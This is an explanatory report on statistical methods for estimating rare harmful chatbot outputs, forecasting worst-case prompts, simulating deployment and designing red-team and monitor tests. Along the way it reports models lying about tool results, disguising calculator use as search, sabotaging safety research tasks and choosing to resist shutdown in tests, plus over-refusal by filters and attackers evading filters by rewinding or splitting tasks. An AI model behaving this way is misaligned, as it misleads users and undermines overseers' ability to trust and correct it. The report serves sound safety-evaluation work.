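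| Type of request | Reference rate | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble | Spread of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
| illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

Weighted ensemble sampling came closer to the reference rate each time. But for the first two types, direct sampling would probably have done as well, because harm rates of 3% or 4% are not rare. Only the third row suggests that weighted ensemble sampling is more efficient, and that result comes from five runs.

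The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about seven times as common, and reused old samples. Their estimates were then off by 1% to 14%, while those from two methods with specially built proposals were off by about 60%. A proposal built for one kind of harm may rarely produce text that only the new definition covers. A company that widens its safety policy could therefore reuse weighted ensemble samples without running the model again.

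Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also approach rare text gradually in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, using a technique from physics. They cut a finished text at a random point and let the model write a new ending. The software is more likely to keep the new version if it scores higher on the property of interest, so the texts become more extreme as the process repeats. They then combine runs with weaker and stronger preferences for high scores to calculate how likely the original model is to produce such texts.

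They applied this technique to an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and measured how hard its stories were to read and how probable they were. When Yang and colleagues tried the technique on their token events, it was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They suggest that small edits rarely lead from ordinary text to an isolated failure.

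### Estimating from the model's internals

All these methods require examples of the failure, at least from a less safe model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a tester could do without them. They gave small models random inputs, used greedy decoding and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely output. The randomness in their tests therefore comes from the input, not from sampling the reply.

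For each of eight kinds of input, researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random examples to establish the true probability of each output token. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate those probabilities.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, instead records the activations just before the model's final step and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. It is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

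Importance sampling did better overall on models with one, two and four layers, although the decomposition beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton nevertheless argue that methods based on internals will be needed, because a search can fail completely. Their example is a program that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. But the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability is easy to estimate as one in 2²⁵⁶. A model could likewise have a failure whose trigger no search finds. A developer could also train the model to lower an estimate based on its internals, without an example of the failure.

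In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used splitting on the same task. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event happens when the score passes zero. The method starts with a set of activations, sets a threshold that excludes the lowest scores, and copies the activations that pass it. It moves each copy to a nearby point that still passes the threshold, then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each round.

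Changes to the model's activations have to stay close to what real inputs produce, so the researchers first fitted a statistical distribution to activations from real inputs. A poor fit at the extremes makes the estimate wrong. The software may also find activations that no real text could produce.

To compare methods, researchers need a score for estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score is

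p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the score infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally have. Parulekar and Liu instead propose the score

∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero. The score penalizes over- and underestimates by the same factor about equally when α is 1.5, and penalizes underestimates more when α is higher. The researchers also multiply each score by p^(α−2), so that the same proportional error counts about equally for a one-in-a-billion event and a one-in-100,000 event.

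The best method depended on α. At 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer one. At 2, the decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. Safety testers should choose α before they see the results, and they have reason to choose the higher value because an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous product, which is worse than the delay to a safe one that an overestimate could cause.

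Hilton and his colleagues have since developed methods that need no samples. Their paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method for simple layered networks with random parameters, which calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. According to Parulekar and Liu, it can beat sampling even on some low-probability events. Hilton and his colleagues also discuss using such methods to make training more efficient when rare events account for most of the loss. A trained chatbot has a much more complicated internal structure than a random network, so this work supports the general approach but does not yet give developers a usable safety test.

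### From single replies to conversations

Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations with a user simulator. The simulator writes the user's messages and the less safe model writes the replies. As before, uₜ is the user's message at turn t, aₜ the reply and hₜ₋₁ everything earlier. The weight of a whole conversation is its probability with the target divided by its probability with the less safe model. The factors for the user's messages are the same in both, so they cancel, which leaves

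w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ) / g(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The estimate is the average of w × H, where H is now 1 if the judge finds the whole conversation harmful.

The obstacle is again that effects multiply across turns. The weights always average 1, so their spread depends on their second moment, the average of w². If each turn doubles the second moment regardless of earlier turns, ten turns multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and 20 turns by about a million. A common rule of thumb divides the number of conversations by the second moment, so 10,240 ten-turn conversations would give only about as much information as ten equally weighted ones.

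Doubling per turn is not a pessimistic assumption. It is what the well-matched proposal in the first table would cause, if its harmless replies also kept the target's proportions. Suppose a tester uses that proposal at every turn, the turns are independent, and one harmful reply makes a conversation harmful. The number of conversations needed for a typical error of 10% would be:

| Length | Harm probability | Direct sampling | Importance sampling |
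|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 10 turns | 0.1% | 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| 20 turns | 0.2% | 50,000 | about 5,200,000 |

Most of the target's harmful conversations contain only one harmful reply. The less safe model gives a harmful reply in about half of all turns, so it almost never produces a 20-turn conversation with only one harmful reply. It is therefore a far worse way to sample long conversations than direct sampling, even though it is an excellent proposal for single replies.

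If one bad reply is enough to cause harm, the tester could use the less safe model at one randomly chosen turn and the target at the others, then weight the results to correct for the substitution. In this example, about 100 conversations would again be enough at either length. Harm from gradual drift is harder to estimate because the tester has to use the less safe model at many turns, and each substitution makes the weights vary more.

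Angell and colleagues leave the multi-turn formula to future work because of limited computing power, and none of the other studies cited in this section reports testing it. Yang and colleagues' tests used texts of at most 50 tokens, whereas a conversation with 20 replies of 200 tokens each has 4,000 tokens of replies.

Other methods avoid multiplying ratios. Logit Path Extrapolation suggests measuring how often whole conversations fail with each blend of two models, then extrapolating along a straight line. But its published test covers only single replies, and nobody knows whether the straight line would hold over many turns. With weighted ensemble sampling, a tester could pause after each reply and copy the conversations that seem to be heading for harm. The tester would need an early sign of harm, which may be hard to define when every message looks acceptable.

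Making the chatbot less safe also doesn't make rare users more common. If harm requires a message that only one simulated user in 1,000 would write, then 999 of every 1,000 conversations can't produce that harm, whichever model replies. A tester could sample such users more often and correct for this by weighting, but that adds another ratio to the product. The estimate would still describe only simulated users.

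### Access, model size and judges

Most of these methods need the model's parameters or token probabilities, which outside testers usually do not have for commercial chatbots. Developers do have them, and often also have less safe versions of the model from earlier in training. Liu and colleagues' method can use a judge's score instead of activations, so it could work for an outsider who can make the model continue a partly written reply. In all three rows of the Llama test, however, that version was less accurate than the one using activations.

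The tested models are also small, ranging from networks with one to four layers to open chatbots such as Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. None of the tests on harmful requests used a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. Angell and colleagues explain how to include the reasoning in the weight while judging only the final answer. But with several thousand tokens of reasoning, the weight becomes a product of several thousand ratios, so a single reply could be as hard to handle as a long conversation.

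Efficient sampling does not remove the judge's mistakes, and importance sampling can greatly increase the error from a single false flag. Suppose the target gives a certain refusal 90% of the time and the less safe model gives it 9% of the time, so that refusal has a weight of 10. One false flag on it among 1,000 replies adds 10/1,000, or 1%, to the estimate. If the true harm probability is one in 10,000, the estimate is then about 100 times too high. Such false flags are easy to find because a few flagged replies with very large weights make up most of the total, and a person can read those first. That check does not find harmful replies the judge missed, because they add nothing to the total.

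## Can a small test predict behaviour across millions of conversations?

Even an exact harm probability describes only one prompt. Users will send a released chatbot millions of prompts that no tester wrote, so the developer has to infer from a small set of test prompts how the chatbot will handle the rest. This is harder because similar prompts often have different harm probabilities.

### One request, many wordings

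Angell and colleagues asked another chatbot, Grok-3, to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings contain no jailbreaks. The team estimated the harm probability of each wording by importance sampling. The table shows how much that probability changed with the wording for two requests, both about prejudice, that the team picked at random.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
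|---|---|---|---|
| first | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| first | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| first | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| second | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| second | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| second | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high by chance, so the team checked it directly. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 replies to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some rewordings soften the request, though. One leaves out the user's admission that the plan is a trick, and a helpful answer to that version may do less harm.

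If users chose equally often among the 26 wordings of the second request, Phi-4's average harm probability would be at least 0.19/26, or 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the figure for the original wording. A tester who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would miss almost all of the risk. To estimate an average over users, it is therefore better to sample one reply to each of 10,000 wordings than 10,000 replies to one wording. Repeated samples of the same prompt are more useful for identifying which prompts are dangerous.

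### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger set. The study, led from Anthropic, forecasts three quantities for n prompts with harm probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest of the n harm probabilities.
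- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful reply if each prompt gets one reply, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These can differ widely, as two invented sets of 10,000 prompts show:

| Harm probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency above 50% | Aggregate risk |
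|---|---|---|---|
| one prompt has 60%, the rest have 0 | 60% | 0.01% | 60% |
| every prompt has 0.03% | 0.03% | 0 | 95% |

A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably produce a harmful reply would find none in the second set, even though the set as a whole is very likely to produce at least one.

Most harm probabilities lie close to zero, so the method first converts each one into a score that spreads them out:

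ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, ln S approaches a straight line.

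Now let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and ln(1/n) = −ln n, so

−ln n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print the last formula with −b, but the plus sign follows from the line above it.) Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The tester finds a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score represents one prompt in 1,000 and the tenth highest one in 100.

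For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth highest harm probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 changes the exponent from −6 to −4, which is two thirds of its previous size. If the line continues, the next exponents are −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19. The predicted worst-query risk is then 0.2% for 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

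One unusual prompt can change the prediction a lot. If the highest harm probability in the test had been 10⁻³, the prediction for 100,000 prompts would be 18%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used questions about 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The researchers tested between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and used the results to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the test scores.

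The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error, and it happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts based on the bell curve.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten, the others must typically have been off by a factor of more than 1,000. Larger tests reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 20 with 1,000. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were more accurate, with an average error of about a factor of six, while the bell curve was off by a factor of thousands.

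For most of these results, the researchers measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact, or a keyword within that sentence. They could calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling replies. But a model can reveal the same fact in many other sentences, so the fixed sentence may be far less likely than a harmful answer of any kind.

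A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies to each prompt and counted a reply as harmful if it contained the keyword anywhere. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among as many as 10,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for assuming that no prompt in the larger set would exceed the highest risk in the test. When the worst-query risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time. The keyword check is crude because it would count a refusal that mentions the keyword as harmful.

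Jones and colleagues also tried inputs that were not attacks. They generated about 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller for the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those for which no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. The errors for those questions were 14 and 18 points.

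### New wordings of old requests

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast, without extending a line beyond the data. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings as a test set to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. If 1% of the test prompts have a harm probability above some level, the formula for repeated samples gives a 39% chance that at least one of 50 new prompts exceeds that level. They report that such forecasts were reliable at several levels. They also estimated harm probabilities from sampled replies that a judge had graded, so they did not need a fixed sentence as a substitute.

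However, the split makes the task easier than it sounds. With 25 wordings per request and a random 30% in the test, the chance that none of a request's wordings is in the test is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. Nearly all the "unseen" prompts were therefore new wordings of requests that the test already covered. Keeping whole requests out of the test would show whether the forecast also works for new subjects. The formula also predicts no chance of exceeding the highest level in the test, whereas the straight-line method is meant to estimate that chance. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the straight-line method.

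### What can change after the test

Both forecasts assume the prompts in the test and in later use come from the same distribution. Suppose all harm arises in one kind of conversation, and a new feature raises its share of traffic from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The failure rate would rise tenfold even though the model is the same. More samples from the old mix would only measure the old rate more precisely.

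Attackers deliberately change the mix of prompts a chatbot receives. Jones and colleagues drew each prompt in their experiments independently from a fixed source, but real attackers learn from refusals, and once somebody publishes a prompt that works, thousands of people can copy it. A prompt that was one in 100,000 during the test could become one of the most common.

The model behind a single API name can also change, as the Princeton audit found for GPT-5. These forecasts, like all bounds based on sampling, also assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

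Finally, both studies forecast single replies. A tester could in principle apply the same formulas to conversations by estimating each opening message's harm probability as the share of its simulated conversations that end in harm. Simulating 100 conversations from each of 1,000 openings would mean running 100,000 in total, and any flaws in the user simulator would carry over to the forecast.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

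A developer with an existing product can avoid inventing prompts by using the conversations people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
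3. Have a judge model check that reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
4. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The table shows some GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

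| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
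| "calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Its forecast rate was about 21 times too low, and the rate tripled when it was forecast to fall sharply. The forecasts for delusional beliefs and emotional dependence were also in the wrong direction. These two behaviours are the closest to the harm seen in long conversations, and testing one reply at a time may not suit them well, though the study does not establish that this caused the errors.

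Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The simulation also predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's older method, which uses difficult prompts that had previously caused failures. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the older method in seven.

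Assuming that each rate will stay the same is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the baseline is bound to do badly in those cases, and a developer cannot identify them before release.

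The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these did not beat either comparison method by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison data, both of which had favoured the simulation, and its advantage over the difficult prompts was then only just significant (p = 0.047). The method shows promise, but its best results come from forecasts registered after the model's release.

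### Why the forecasts missed

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Any gap between the simulated and real rates in this test must come mainly from differences between the simulation and the product, such as how web search works, and these differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

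This is fairly good evidence that conversations with one model can stand in for conversations with its close successor. That might not hold for a much more capable model, because people may use it for different things. Within a single release, rates typically varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The team suggests using only the most recent conversations, which would reduce the error from changes in use.

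OpenAI says it does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost five times a day. The study also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. A retrospective check showed that the simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that behaviour was fairly common, so the result is only weak evidence that the simulation would reveal rarer ones.

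OpenAI has continued to use the approach. It estimated rates of disallowed content on user traffic before releasing GPT-5.5, and its safety report for GPT-5.6 includes a section of forecasts. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 random tasks could still occur in up to one in 18,000.

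### Can outsiders do the same?

Outside testers do not have ChatGPT's private conversations. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

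Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but not to certify a low rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks. WildChat contains little of either, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

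Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order was almost the same as in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also predicts serious failures, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common, minor failures. If the second explanation is right, the agreement does not show that a test on short, everyday chats can predict rare and serious harm.

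## What testing would support a claim that a chatbot is safe, and who does it?

A claim that a chatbot is safe is testable only if it specifies the harm, the users, the product's settings, the number of turns, the highest acceptable failure rate and the confidence required. A developer who leaves any of these open can pick the most flattering result. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which covers its pre-release tests, gives two results for suicide and self-harm. The model's replies to single risky messages were harmless 99.3% of the time, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations in which a simulated user kept talking, with a margin of 14 percentage points either way.

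The second test uses a stricter standard as well as more turns, so the four in ten conversations that fell short were not necessarily all dangerous. The main weakness Anthropic's reviewers describe is that the model, while discouraging self-harm, sometimes acknowledged that it can bring relief. Someone could cite either test's figure to support a claim that the model is "safe on self-harm".

### From a claim to a test plan

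Suppose a company wants to release a general chatbot for adults. It could make two claims:

- Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all conversations of up to 20 turns involve serious harm.
- Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations of up to 100 turns with users in a mental health crisis involve serious harm.

Serious harm here means the chatbot encourages suicide or violence, gives practical help with either, or strengthens a delusion over the conversation. Two trained people read the whole transcript and decide whether any of these happened. The two claims cover the English version of the released app at its default settings, and the company wants 95% confidence that both are true.

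The first claim is not enough by itself. If one conversation in 100 involves a user in crisis, the chatbot could fail in 1% of those conversations and still meet the overall limit.

The company can't derive its limits from statistics alone. With a million conversations a day, the first limit still allows up to 100 serious failures daily. The company should set its limits before it sees any results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that scores on the biological-weapons tests rose, but it was unclear what score would have triggered the next risk threshold.

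### How many ordinary conversations?

To have 95% confidence in both claims together, the company can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each. At that level, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.7/n after n conversations with no failures, 5.6/n after one failure and 7.2/n after two. If the judge model catches only 90% of failures, the company also has to divide by 0.9. For the first claim, this gives:

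| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a chatbot with a tenth of the permitted failure rate fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41,000 | 31% |
| 1 | 62,000 | 11% |
| 2 | 80,000 | 4% |

The smallest test would reject a very good chatbot almost a third of the time, which would tempt the company to repeat the test until the chatbot passed. Allowing two failures takes about twice as many conversations but makes rejecting a very good chatbot much less likely. The second claim has a limit ten times higher, so testing it takes a tenth as many conversations, or about 8,000.

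These numbers apply only if the conversations are independent, so each conversation should have its own opening. For the first claim, the company can draw openings at random from recent conversations whose users have agreed to this. For the second, clinicians can help write and check the openings. A user simulator then continues each conversation, and it must be able to change the subject or leave, as a real person would. The chatbot runs at the temperature used in the released product, with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), memory features and filters.

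The company also has to check the judge, which it could do by mixing in 300 conversations that people have confirmed as harmful, including some where the harm builds gradually. If the judge flags 285 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate starts at about 92%, so assuming 90% is reasonable. Reading a random sample of 500 unflagged conversations would add little, because even finding no failures would only rule out a missed-failure rate above 0.6%, 60 times the first limit.

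If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, people will have to read and rule out about 880 false alarms across the two tests.

### A separate budget for attackers

Ordinary conversations show how often harm occurs in normal use, but not how hard it is to cause harm deliberately. To measure that, the company could choose 60 harmful goals and assign each to an attacker, who gets 400 messages and can restart or return to an earlier point. Some attackers should be people and others automated. If all 60 attacks fail, similar attacks could still succeed up to about 5% of the time.

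When some campaigns succeed, the company should report how many had succeeded after 10, 100 and 400 messages. An attack that works after five messages is a bigger problem than one that takes 350, because far more people will send five messages and the provider has less time to notice.

Anthropic uses a similar design to test protections against cyberattacks. An automated attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times. It learns when a filter has blocked it and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Software then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in a sealed test environment, so no judge has to decide whether a reply looks dangerous.

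Combining the results of the two kinds of test would give a meaningless number. If the chatbot fails in two of 80,000 ordinary conversations and 15 of 60 attack campaigns, the combined failure rate is 0.02%. If the company ran 600 campaigns with the same success rate, the combined rate would be about nine times as high, although the chatbot had not changed. The chatbot should therefore have to meet a separate limit on each test.

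Successful attacks also differ in severity. Anthropic rates them by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to use them in a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. These ratings are more informative than an attack success rate that counts every success equally.

### When to test again

A change to a product's filters is a reason to test again, even if the model stays the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, in August 2026, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests. The aim was to reduce false alarms, and the safeguards still blocked work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but test results from the old filters do not show how the new ones perform.

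The company in the example could repeat the whole plan for each new model. After a change to the system prompt, memory or filters, it could repeat the 8,000 crisis conversations and the attack campaigns, where a small change is most likely to matter. It should publish the results for every version it tests, including those that fail.

### The model and the product

People who use an app talk to more than a language model. The app adds a system prompt, and separate classifiers may block a message or send it to a different model. Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1 both without a system prompt and with the one it uses on claude.ai, its consumer website:

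| Test | Without a system prompt | With claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| harmless replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 99.53% ± 0.08 |
| appropriate conversations, child safety | 84% ± 6 | 100% |
| appropriate conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |
| appropriate conversations, elections | 90% ± 5 | 88% ± 6 |

The system prompt made a large difference for suicide and self-harm but no clear difference for elections, so a tester could not have predicted the right-hand column from the left-hand one. Both columns leave out the released product's additional safeguards, such as real-time classifiers and later investigation of suspicious use. They therefore probably overstate the harm that gets through on the website, but they don't show by how much.

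The model and the filter should be tested together, because multiplying the results of separate tests can understate how often the product fails. Suppose the model fails in 1 in 1,000 conversations and the filter, tested separately, catches 90% of harmful ones. The product will fail in 1 in 10,000 conversations only if the filter also catches 90% of the conversations in which this model fails. If the model refuses obvious requests and fails mainly on subtle ones, the filter may miss most of the failures.

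Filters can also make test results misleading. Outside evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of one benchmark's long, practical tasks, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The safeguards classed science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through a task. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the reply, so a tester who saved only the replies would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

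Tests of the model alone are still useful because other companies build products on it with their own instructions. Anthropic advises these companies to add safeguards. If the whole product fails, testing the parts separately also helps the developer find out whether the model or a filter is responsible.

### Monitoring whole conversations

A filter that checks each message and reply separately will miss harm that builds up over many turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a monitor that also uses the earlier turns. It tracks how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated and whether the chatbot has become more compliant.

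Such a monitor could score perfectly on CoSafe, an existing collection of conversations, just by counting user messages, because every harmful conversation has three and every harmless one has one. Mishra and colleagues therefore built 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each, pairing harmful conversations with harmless ones on the same topic.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful conversation a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Three existing models that read whole transcripts scored almost 1.0 on the artificial conversations. On 972 conversations with attacks written by people, one of those models, Llama Guard 3, fell to 0.695, while another, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.997. The team's own monitor, trained only on artificial conversations, scored 0.919.

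A monitor's score on artificial conversations can therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles real attacks. Even the second test may overstate how well the detectors work. Its harmful conversations came from CoSafe and its harmless ones from a different collection, so a detector could partly be recognising differences in style. AUROC also does not measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise at the threshold a company chooses, which matters a lot when harmful conversations are rare.

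Some attacks extend beyond a single conversation. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce software exploits. No test produced a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and in four of those sessions they got a working exploit with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so the added danger may be small. But a monitor that checked one conversation at a time would have had little to detect. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models, now handle context across conversations better.

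### Who tests, and what they publish

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house and hired outside testers for some of the rest. Governments also run tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critique from a Norwegian research organisation, describes British government tests in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. MLCommons and Cisco publish comparisons across companies, but neither has a developer's access to private conversations or internal filters.

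For its conversation tests, Anthropic has policy experts write a description of a user's character, aims and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user, and a conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the pass rates do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Anthropic also warns against comparing scores between subjects because each subject has its own grading rules.

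Its new test of political influence campaigns has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Even if all 160 conversations had passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be between 1.9% and 17%, depending on how strongly the scenario determined the outcome.

The margins of error for suicide and self-harm suggest an even smaller test, with about 45 independent conversations if they are ordinary 95% intervals. Claude Fable 5 scored 58% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 54%. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, so the four-point difference is probably chance. A test this small can't support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 conversations.

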